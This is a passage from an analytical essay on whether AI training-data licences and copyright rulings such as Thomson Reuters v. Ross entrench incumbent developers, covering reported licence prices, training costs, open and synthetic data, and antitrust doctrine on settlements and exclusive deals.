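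Chhabria thought authors had a much better argument, now called market dilution. A model trained on novels can help users produce enormous numbers of new ones, which may reduce sales of the originals even if the new books copy nothing from them. He expected this argument to win in many cases, but Meta won because the authors offered almost no evidence for it. Alsup rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

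If other judges follow Chhabria on dilution, a start-up may need licences even if no incumbent has ever bought one. That could make entry just as expensive, but the incumbents' deals would not be the cause. Chhabria was not worried that the need for licences would stop AI development, because he expected companies with so much money at stake to find a way to pay. This is plausible for Meta, but less so for a company that has yet to raise the money.

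Neither ruling binds other judges. The Ninth Circuit might have made Alsup's view a precedent for the western states, or overturned it, but the settlement ended the case first. A newcomer can cite his ruling but can't know whether it would have survived an appeal.

### The Copyright Office's position

The US Copyright Office had taken a position between these extremes in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It thought that training without a licence should count against developers under the fourth factor where they can get the licences they need. Where licensing is unworkable for some kind of work, the Office thought the factor may favour the developer, because there is no functioning market to harm. It also accepted the idea of market dilution, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory.

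This approach makes one developer's licence more important to others, because a signed contract is good evidence that licensing works. It also allows the answer to vary by type of work, so a developer might have to pay for news archives, which a few large publishers own, but not for old forum posts by millions of people. As incumbents make deals for new types of work, they may reduce what a newcomer can use for free.

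The Office did not settle whose needs a licensing market has to meet. A $250 million contract shows that OpenAI could get a licence, but a start-up might argue that no market exists for a company of its size. I know of no ruling on this argument, and a judge might answer that a market can exist even if many buyers cannot afford it. The Office's report is advisory, so judges do not have to follow it.

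### Ross Intelligence and its training data

The copyright owner did best in the case with the weakest evidence of a licensing market, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto. They entered an IBM competition with the idea of a search engine that could answer legal questions in plain language. Their product searched about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, and returned relevant passages without writing any text of its own.

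To train the system, Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. Westlaw already had something similar in its headnotes, short summaries of points of law that link to passages in court opinions. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* that Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

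Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from the company LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The memos' writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and they labelled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Ross copied a small share of Westlaw's headnotes. In its request for an appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) put the share at 0.076% of more than 28 million. Bibas compared a batch of headnotes with the memos one at a time and found that Ross had clearly infringed 2,243 of them, or about 0.008% of the total. He left thousands of others for trial.

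Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. After Thomson Reuters sued, Ross brought antitrust counterclaims, accusing Thomson Reuters of tying its search tool to its database of legal opinions so that customers had to take both. Bibas ruled against Ross on those claims. He also rejected its copyright misuse defence, because Ross had not shown that Thomson Reuters had used its copyrights to stifle competition.

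The cost of the lawsuit had already forced Ross to close by then, so a precedent about licensing markets did not cause its closure. A clearer rule in favour of developers might have helped Ross by ending the case sooner, but until 2025 Bibas thought a jury should decide most of it.

### A market without any sales

In 2023, Bibas thought a jury should consider whether Thomson Reuters would ever use its headnotes to train AI or sell them for that purpose. In 2025 he changed his mind and found that Ross had harmed two markets, one for legal research services and a potential one for data to train legal AI. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used its own data for training, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough."

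Bibas also put the burden of proof on Ross, which had to show that these markets did not exist or that its copying would not affect them. This is difficult for a small company because the best evidence is in other companies' confidential contracts. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose licences had been important in *Texaco*, predicted after the ruling that the burden would become harder to meet as developers and publishers announced more deals.

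Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, so it hadn't lost a fee it wanted from Ross. Judge Bibas could still count the harm because the law protects markets that owners might develop later. This is worse for an entrant than an expensive licence, because the owner can refuse to sell to the entrant and then cite the sales it might make to someone else.

Bibas did not think Ross had needed the headnotes, because it could have created the same kind of material itself or hired LegalEase to do so without copying. He distinguished earlier cases in which judges had let companies copy software to make compatible products, because those companies had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. A frontier developer may have a stronger argument than Ross did that it needs to copy, because it could hire lawyers to write 25,000 memos but could not hire people to write billions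 of documents.

The value of an incumbent's licence as evidence therefore depends heavily on which approach a judge takes:

| Approach | Do lost training fees count? | What another developer's licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup and Chhabria | No, because the training is transformative | Nothing on this point |
| Copyright Office | Yes, if developers can realistically get licences | Possibly a lot, because it shows that licensing works |
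| Bibas | Yes, even if the market is only potential | Some, because it makes the market harder to disprove |

Lemley and Noti-Victor's argument is strongest under the Copyright Office's approach and fails under Judge Alsup's. An owner may win under Judge Bibas's approach without relying on incumbents' licences.

### How far the Third Circuit's ruling goes

Thomson Reuters argued to the Third Circuit that Ross had harmed both Westlaw subscriptions and the emerging market for AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). The judges seemed more interested in the subscriptions. They spent much of the June 2026 hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative, as Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*.

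The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29 but initially sealed its reasoning, so the first news stories could report only the result. Some later coverage turned the decision into a general rule. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) presented it as a ruling that such training is not fair use. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) went further, reporting that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

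Montgomery-Reeves described the case much more modestly, as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her summary of the decision, she gave two main reasons for rejecting fair use: Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She did not mention a licensing market there. She also pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI.

Those facts make the case quite different from the ones against frontier developers. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that the headnotes were less creative than most of the works in those cases. A general chatbot also competes less directly with any one book than Ross did with Westlaw.

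The broad reading does have some basis. Mills quotes the court as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Mills reports that the court also noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, and concluded that the lack of licences to other companies did not disprove a market. Mills's article is not very reliable, since it also seems to describe the Third Circuit as affirming a finding in *Bartz*, a case that court never reviewed. But if the quotation is accurate, an appeals court has now counted harm to a training market even though the owner had not licensed the material to anyone else.

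That does not amount to the rule Mills describes. The defendant was a direct competitor whose use the court did not consider transformative, and even *Bill Graham* allows judges to count lost fees in such a case. The passage about licensing may not matter if a later judge finds that training a chatbot is transformative, but it will be a useful precedent for owners if the judge disagrees. Madigan (2026) takes the owners' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published on the Copyright Alliance's website.

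Authors Alliance, a non-profit group that favours broad access to writing, thinks the court was wrong about merger as well as fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Merger is the doctrine that copyright does not protect words if there are very few ways to express the idea behind them. If Ross had won on merger for some headnotes, Thomson Reuters would have had no right to charge for copying them.

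The ruling most clearly affects start-ups that want to train on an established company's database and then compete with it, in law or perhaps in medicine or finance. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) supported Ross in the appeal. A company training a general-purpose model can more easily argue that its purpose is different.

### What could still change

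Ross has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to reconsider the case. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes Ross's argument that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question." Federal appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Unless the Third Circuit grants this one or the Supreme Court intervenes, the panel's ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands.

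It does not bind Judge Stein in New York, who has yet to rule on fair use in the OpenAI cases. He has to follow *Texaco*, *Bill Graham* and the Google Books decision. His ruling will be a better test of the entrenchment argument, because news publishers have sold many licences and OpenAI has bought some of them. If he counts those deals against OpenAI, publishers will cite his decision against developers that have never bought a licence. If he finds training transformative, *Bill Graham* gives him a good reason to ignore the licences.

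Rights holders are also suing on grounds that do not depend on a licensing market. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their websites and bypassed technical protections. If publishers win such cases, a newcomer might have to pay for access even where training itself is fair use.

### Discounting incumbents' licences

Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to give little weight to licences that incumbents have signed. The internet radio case offers some precedent, since regulators there discarded most of the record companies' contracts. The federal rules of evidence also stop parties from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid. It is less clear how far that protection extends to a licence signed under the threat of a lawsuit.

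If judges gave these licences less weight, developers would have less to gain from using them to deter entrants and more reason to buy them for ordinary purposes. In the earlier example, the damage to the developer's other cases cut the benefit of a licence from $30 million to $10 million. If judges ignored the licence in those cases, the developer would get the full $30 million. Rights holders might therefore sell more licences, though each would be less useful in court.

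Judges would still have to decide which companies count as incumbents. Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021, and a large company entering AI today may have far more money than an established developer. Judges would also find it hard to justify ignoring a contract that both sides signed for good commercial reasons, since it may be the best evidence of what the data is worth.

Courts could instead give more weight to licences that small developers have bought. If start-ups regularly buy training data and still manage to compete, the market is probably open to newcomers. Rights holders would then have a reason to offer start-ups affordable terms, because the deals would help them in court. Some rights holders might sign only a few token deals, so a judge would need to check whether the licences covered enough data to train a useful model.

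Judges could avoid guessing about motives by following the Google Books decision and asking what each licence allows. Sag makes a similar argument in his brief in the OpenAI cases. Judges would have to read confidential contracts, but courts regularly do that under orders that keep the terms secret.

None of these proposals would have helped Ross much. Thomson Reuters did not need to point to another developer's licence to win, and it had refused to sell Ross a licence.

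## What licensed data costs compared with an entrant's other costs

Unlike Thomson Reuters, many rights holders have sold licences to more than one AI developer. Whether a newcomer could buy one too depends on what the data costs and how much the newcomer must already spend on chips and staff.

### Reported prices

Most contracts are confidential, so the prices below come from news reports and company accounts, except one that a trade website calculated by subtraction.

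| Owner | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| Reddit | OpenAI | About $70 million a year (inferred) |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | $10 million |

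The $250 million that OpenAI is paying News Corp includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to The Japan Times (2024). Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and a newcomer whose model nobody uses yet could not pay this way. Meta's deal lets it train on News Corp's archives and retrieve new articles for its users (Roush, 2026, *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*). Amazon likewise bought the rights to train on New York Times content and show summaries of it, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. Amazon's payments equal nearly 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue, according to To Vima.

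The People Inc. figure is from Price's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) gives the Microsoft price for academic books and journals, and reports that Taylor & Francis's parent company, Informa, sold $75 million of data access in 2024.

Reddit's prices are less certain. Fortune (2024) cited reports that Google was paying $60 million a year. Before going public, Reddit valued the data licences it had signed in January 2024 at a total of $203 million over two to three years, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI signed later, and neither it nor Reddit has disclosed the price. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* reached its figure by subtracting Google's share from Reddit's licensing revenue of about $130 million a year, which assumes that Reddit had no other paying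 licensees.

Other licensing deals cost less. In 2024 OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). The magazine publisher Future told its shareholders that its OpenAI contract was too small to matter financially.

### Which licences are exclusive

García calls several deals exclusive, including OpenAI's with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and Amazon's with The New York Times. Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp have all sold to OpenAI's competitors. Reddit also licenses to Google. The Associated Press added Google in January 2025 and, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, Anthropic in November 2026. News Corp sold to Meta after García's article, so OpenAI no longer has sole access to News Corp's archives, if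 it ever did.

Other owners have also sold to more than one AI developer. Condé Nast, which had already sold to OpenAI and Amazon, signed with Meta in November 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Taylor & Francis told The Bookseller that Microsoft's access was "non-exclusive" and disclosed a second AI customer within a week, according to Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers’ articles to Microsoft AI*. Among García's examples, only The New York Times has no second AI buyer on Press Gazette's list, so its licence to Amazon could be exclusive.

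García's worry still applies in a weaker form because, as Peukert points out, a licence that is open to others can still favour the largest buyers. The second and third buyers also tend to be Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2026 Apple made deals with more than 20 news organisations on undisclosed terms, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. The number of buyers is good evidence that no single developer has exclusive access to the news, but it does not show that a start-up could buy the same archives.

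Smaller companies do buy news, usually on different terms. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine, pays publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work, and more than 500 publications have joined. Perplexity also shares revenue with some publishers. Neither arrangement requires a large upfront payment. But these companies mostly buy material to retrieve and quote. Le Monde's contract with Perplexity excludes training, and Agence France-Presse licenses news to the French developer Mistral for its chatbot. There is much less public evidence that a start-up can buy training rights in exchange for a share of future revenue.

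Lists of deals also miss most of the market. Rob Kelly's newsletter counted 91 public deals by June 2026, 24 of them OpenAI's. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 unannounced deals for each public one (Media and the Machine, *AI Content Licensing Deals*, 2026). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the total at about 280 in April. Exclusive contracts may be more common among the unannounced deals.

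### What the Open Markets Institute found

*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* is a 2026 study of the licensing market that Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya wrote for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. It draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and companies that broker licences, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

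*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Radsch, Brookings, 2026) describes a market with three tiers. In the first, a few famous publishers sign confidential contracts with the largest developers. In the second, more than a dozen intermediaries let developers pay for each page they collect or use. The third tier, which includes most local newspapers and individual writers, gets nothing.

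Even publishers with licensing deals were losing readers. In the study's figures, as reported by Price, the rate at which people clicked through from an AI product to these publishers' sites fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025. For publishers without deals, it fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. The figures come from TollBit, an intermediary that sells licensing tools. A publisher that once accepted traffic as part of its payment may now want more cash, which would raise the price for the next buyer.

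In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch argues that smaller AI companies cannot bear the legal risk of using data without permission. Microsoft and Google can promise to cover their customers' legal costs if a rights holder sues, but a small developer cannot. It also lacks the staff to negotiate with hundreds of publishers. A marketplace with standard terms would help with both problems.

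But some intermediaries keep 30% to 50% of what the buyer pays. Microsoft and Cloudflare now run marketplaces too, and Microsoft was the first buyer in its own, for its Copilot assistant. Radsch worries about publishers that depend on the companies taking their traffic. A new developer might similarly have to buy its data through a competitor that can see what it is buying.

Google has a further advantage that licence prices don't reflect. Publishers depend on its search engine for readers, so they find it difficult to block Google from collecting their pages. The magazine group Penske has sued Google, alleging that it cannot keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from normal search results. A newcomer has no search traffic to offer, so publishers can block it much more easily.

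The study's interviewees were mainly people who sell content or broker its sale. They are well placed to explain why small publishers go unpaid, but they would know less about developers that looked at the prices and gave up.

### Fees beside revenue, chips and staff

The News Corp licence costs OpenAI about $50 million a year. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical small developer.

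| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $3.7 billion | $50 billion | $100 million |
| $50 million as a share | 1.4% | 0.1% | 50% |

The same fee is 500 times as large a share of the small developer's revenue as it is of OpenAI's today. News Corp would probably not ask the small developer for $50 million, since it would get nothing if the developer refused. If it charged the 0.1% of revenue that OpenAI now pays, the small developer would owe $100,000, which might barely cover the legal fees.

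OpenAI's other licences add little to its costs. It has agreements with about 35 publishers. If 33 of them get the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI was offering in 2024, and News Corp, People Inc. and Reddit get the reported sums, the total is between $169 million and $301 million a year. This is a rough estimate, because some publishers may get more than $5 million. Even $301 million is 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's costs that quarter were therefore about $21 billion, and these licences would be less than 0.4% of them.

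For a newcomer, the better comparison is with the cost of training a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that chips and staff had each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Buying a year of everything OpenAI licenses would add between 17% and 30% to the cost of a $1 billion run. An investor would notice that expense, but it would not be the main obstacle.

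Licence fees make up a larger share of an entrant's costs as training gets cheaper. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). One year of the News Corp licence would cost nine times as much. Licence fees would fall hardest on newcomers that don't need a huge computing budget, which are the ones incumbents have most to fear from.

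However, today's fees are a poor measure of the barrier to entry. If training on public web pages is fair use, a newcomer can leave out News Corp's archive and lose very little training text. If it isn't, the newcomer would need permission for far more than these deals cover.

### Buying and scanning half a million books

A newcomer that wants the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement could pay the rights holders the settlement rate of about $3,000 per book, or $1.45 billion in total. Or it could buy a copy of each book and scan it, which Judge Alsup considered fair use.

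If a used copy costs $15 and scanning it costs another $15, the whole collection would cost $14.5 million, about 1% of the price at the settlement rate. If textbooks and rare titles raised the average cost per book, including scanning, to $100, the total would be only $48 million. A team that scanned 2,000 books a day would finish in about eight months.

The newcomer also has to consider the chance that Alsup was wrong, since no appeals court has reviewed his ruling. If it sees a 10% chance of losing and owing the ordinary minimum of $750 a book, its expected damages are $36 million, more than twice the cost of buying and scanning the books. A firm appellate ruling in favour of developers would therefore save a newcomer more than free books would.

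All those books would supply only a little of the text a large model needs. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 130,000 tokens a book, the collection comes to 63 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, so half a million books would have been about 0.4% of the total. Books may be more useful than their share of the text suggests, because they are long and carefully edited, but a developer would still need other sources for the rest.

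### Why licences cannot cover the whole web

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Sag argues that licences cannot supply training data at that scale. Almost any single work adds close to nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so negotiating a licence for it costs more than the work is worth. A developer can sensibly bargain only with the few owners that hold clear rights to large collections.

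They also don't own enough text. Sag and his co-author Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would take about 316,000 years to write as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. That implies roughly 47 million tokens a year, so a century of the newspaper would be 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.03% of Llama 3's training text.

Amazon pays at least $20 million a year for the newspaper's work. If it paid the same rate per token for 15 trillion tokens, the bill would exceed $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue, so a developer could not license the whole web at that rate. The real price would be much lower, because most web pages are worth less than professional journalism and Amazon is also paying to show summaries.

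Sag adds that Google and OpenAI are paying Reddit for reliable access to its users' posts. Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts and could not sue a developer for infringing it, so a victory on fair use would not remove that cost for a newcomer.

If courts required permission for every work, a newcomer could buy every licence on the market and still lack most of the text it needed. Sag concludes that nobody could train a leading model on licensed and public domain text alone. Incumbents would also need permission for new training, and they would owe damages for past copying. But unless a court made them destroy their existing models, they could keep selling those models and use the models' output to train new ones. Requiring permission could therefore entrench incumbents far more than the present deals do, even though it would also cost them more.

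The Authors Guild's narrower demand, for payment only for professional work, would do less damage. Sag's first objection is weaker against this demand because large publishers hold the rights to much of that work.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents bargain on behalf of creators and developers, which they think could make small licences practical. This could greatly reduce the cost of negotiating each licence, but the payments might still be tiny. If a developer split $100 million evenly across 10 billion web pages, the owners would earn one cent per page, and the agents' work would have to cost less than that.

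Sag cautions that training is not necessarily fair use just because licensing is impractical, since judges could still decide that developers must do without the text.

### Open data, synthetic data and foreign law

Developers can already do without some of the data they would otherwise have to pay to license. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two generations of Llama.

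This shows that a newcomer can build a useful small model without copying anything against its owner's wishes. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the Llama models in the comparison dated from 2023 and today's leading systems are far larger. Open collections also contain little recent journalism or fiction, so models trained on them may be weaker on both.

Synthetic data could fill some of the gaps. Microsoft trained its small Phi-4 model largely on synthetic text, using as the teacher an OpenAI model that had itself learned from human writing. A newcomer without its own strong model has to use someone else's, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have looser terms. DeepSeek, for example, lets others train on its R1 model's output. Synthetic data helps newcomers as long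 as labs keep releasing such models. If they stopped, it would mostly help the companies that already have the best models.

A newcomer could also train in a country with more permissive copyright law. Since 2019, Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, even commercially, unless the copying unreasonably harms the owner. EU law also permits it, except where owners have opted out. American copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely abroad, so a developer could train a model in Japan and sell access to it in the United States. Owners could still sue there if the model's answers reproduced their work.

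Moving abroad to avoid licensing costs has limits. Japan's government has advised that copying a database may fall outside its copyright exception if the owner already sells the database for data analysis. Owners who start selling training data may therefore reduce what newcomers can use for free in Japan as well. The EU expects any company that offers a general-purpose model there to respect rights holders' opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. Developers abroad can still be sued in the United States. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California in 2025.

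### Who has entered since the first deals

The Associated Press signed the first major news licence with OpenAI in July 2023. Since then, several companies, including xAI, have reached or come close to the frontier. Mistral, founded in 2023, released a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

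Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. No Chinese lab appears as a buyer on Press Gazette's list of licences.

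So the voluntary deals of the past three years have not closed the market to entrants, which is what Barnett and the Mercatus Center's Abbott and Marar would expect. But Amazon is not a typical entrant, because it could afford every licence in the first table. The other entrants could still train on most of the web without paying, so this evidence has the same weakness as Korinek and Vipra's. The three companies with the strongest public models were all training large models before the first licence. Their lead may come more from money and chips than from data, and the record of entry is not enough to separate these causes.

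It also leaves out companies that never started. Investors seldom explain what would have stopped them from funding a start-up, but Jurcys and Fenwick quote Rodriguez, an investor in the music company Suno, as saying that if it had begun with deals with record labels, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it." Rodriguez's reason was that Suno needed to build its product "without constraints", which suggests that a cheaper licence might not have helped.

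## When antitrust law reaches a settlement or a licence

Most AI licences never come before a judge, and judges who review class settlements do not have to consider the defendant's competitors. Antitrust law could fill part of that gap, because it applies to private contracts and lets competitors sue over them. But Lemley and Noti-Victor, who suspect that some licences keep start-ups out, do not expect antitrust law to reach many of those licences. They say judges generally penalise a deal that gives a company an advantage only if it also involves problematic conduct, such as collusion, and reduces competition.

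### What a challenger has to prove

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or trying to. At Columbia Law School's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024), Anu Sawkar, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawyer giving her own views, explained that judges read section 1 as a ban on unreasonable agreements only. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are automatically illegal. For most others, judges use the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. If a start-up challenged a licence between a publisher and a large developer, the case would go roughly like this:

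1. The start-up defines a market and shows that the developer has power in it.
2. It shows that the licence harms competition in that market, for example by raising prices. Its own losses are not enough.
3. The developer tries to show that the licence also has benefits for competition, such as a more accurate model.
4. The start-up tries to show that the developer could have got the same benefits in a less harmful way. If that does not settle the matter, the judge weighs the harm against the benefits.

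Few plaintiffs get past the second step. The law professor Michael Carrier found that between 1999 and 2009, judges threw out 97% of the rule-of-reason cases they decided because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition.

Section 2 requires monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, as well as conduct that unfairly excludes competitors. Judges usually look for a market share well above half. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at the frontier, so probably none of them has a monopoly there. A challenger might do better by defining the market as consumer chatbots, where products based on OpenAI's models account for nearly three-quarters of use. Google would be easier to challenge in web search, where a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly.

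A private plaintiff must also show that the loss of competition injured it. A company that has not yet entered the market has to prove that it was ready to, usually with evidence of funding and concrete preparations. Founders who gave up because investors feared licence fees could not do this, although the fees may affect them most. The Justice Department and the FTC can sue without showing such an injury, but they bring few cases.

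### Why the Supreme Court distrusted a payment in *Actavis*

The Supreme Court's most important decision on settlements of this kind is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold a testosterone gel, had sued Actavis for patent infringement because Actavis planned to sell a cheaper generic version. They settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said Solvay was paying Actavis to help promote the gel to doctors. The FTC said that help was worth little and that Solvay was really paying Actavis not to compete.

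The payment was odd because the company that had sued paid the company it had accused, whereas in an ordinary settlement the accused company pays. Hemphill and Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust and Trademark Settlements*, explain why the direction matters. Suppose a patent has ten years left and a 40% chance of being valid. If the companies went to court, the owner would get four years of monopoly on average (40% of ten). If they bargained only over when the generic could go on sale, they would probably agree on a delay of about four years.

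A payment from the owner to the generic company can change the outcome. Suppose the owner earns an extra $300 million for each year the generic is off the market, and the generic company would earn $100 million a year by selling it. Keeping the generic out for the other six years is worth $1.8 billion to the owner and costs the generic company $600 million. If the owner pays $1 billion for the extra delay, it is $800 million better off and the generic company is $400 million better off. Patients and insurers fund these gains by paying higher prices.

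The lower courts had dismissed the FTC's case because the settlement kept Actavis out for no longer than a valid patent would have. The Supreme Court reversed them by five to three. Nobody had established that the patent was valid, and a large unexplained payment suggested that Solvay doubted it. A judge could therefore use the size of the payment as a clue to the patent's weakness, without holding a trial about the patent. Judges must still apply the rule of reason rather than treat these payments as automatically illegal, and the company can defend a payment as a fair price for services or as roughly what it saved in legal costs.

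In AI copyright settlements, the accused infringer usually pays the rights holder, as Anthropic paid the authors who sued it. Anthropic received no payment to shut down Claude or delay a new model. The Court said it did not mean to threaten familiar settlements, such as one in which a company sued for $100 million pays $40 million. Most publishers also don't compete with AI developers in selling models, so the two sides have no shared monopoly to protect.

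*Actavis* might still help a challenger if a developer paid far more than a licence was worth. In the earlier example, Developer B paid $100 million for a licence worth $85 million to it, apart from any effect on entrants. The extra $15 million is a little like Solvay's unexplained payment. But a judge could estimate Solvay's legal costs much more easily than the value of a news archive to an AI company. An overpayment also doesn't restrain anyone by itself, so the challenger would need to find a term in the deal that does.

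### A test that avoids deciding fair use

Hemphill and Hovenkamp developed a way to find such terms while studying 1-800 Contacts, an online seller of contact lenses. It had sued competitors for trademark infringement because their advertisements appeared when people searched for its name on Google. In the settlements, 1-800 Contacts and each of 14 competitors, including Walgreens, agreed not to advertise on searches for the other's name. This made shoppers less likely to learn that some competitors charged less.

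Hemphill and Hovenkamp would look for two warning signs. One is a restriction that the owner could not have won in court. Walgreens had to keep its advertisements off searches for 1-800's name even if they would not have confused anyone, although only confusing advertisements infringe a trademark. The other is a benefit that persuades the accused company to accept more restriction than it would expect from a trial. The benefit could be money, as in *Actavis*, or the owner's promise not to compete either. They would presume that a settlement with neither sign is lawful, and they specifically include ordinary royalty deals.

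The test could work for copyright too, because a judge could apply it without deciding whether training is fair use. A newspaper that beat OpenAI in court could win damages and an order to stop copying its articles, but not an order that OpenAI stop training on other newspapers. If OpenAI won, it could train on the articles for free, but so could everyone else. A settlement that gave OpenAI sole access to the articles would therefore go beyond what either side could have won. That would give a judge good reason to examine the term under the rule of reason, but would not by itself make it illegal.

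The federal appeals court in New York was less suspicious, and in 2021 it overturned the FTC's decision against 1-800. It reasoned that trademark agreements usually deserve deference when competitors have bargained hard over them. Hemphill and Hovenkamp think the court ignored the danger that both companies gain by competing less. Even so, anyone challenging an AI licence in New York would have to explain why it deserves less deference than a trademark agreement.

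### Terms that could keep newcomers out

Exclusive licences are common in copyright and usually legal. Judges ask how much of a market an exclusive contract closes to competitors and for how long. They seldom object if the share is below about 30% or if either side can end the contract quickly. The share depends on what the judge counts as the market. If one developer has exclusive rights to four of ten comparable news archives, it has closed off 40% of the news archives but probably less than 1% of the text on which a model can train. Anyone challenging the licences would need to show that other text cannot replace news. News Corp and the Associated Press have each sold licences to several developers, so those licences would be hard to challenge on these grounds.

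A most-favoured-customer clause guarantees a buyer that nobody else will get a better price. Suppose a publisher charges a large developer $50 million a year and a start-up offers $5 million. The publisher would normally accept, but if the clause obliged it to cut the large developer's price to $5 million as well, it would lose $45 million a year and gain only $5 million. The start-up would get no licence, even though the large developer's contract is not exclusive. The first buyer may want such a clause for an innocent reason, such as the fear that later buyers will pay less. The first version of the Google Books settlement had a similar clause.

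Apple's 2010 contracts with book publishers included a most-favoured-nation clause, which let Apple match any lower price for an e-book elsewhere. This gave the publishers a reason to force Amazon to raise its usual $9.99 price for bestsellers. An appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy. The clause was legal in itself, but it helped the conspiracy work.

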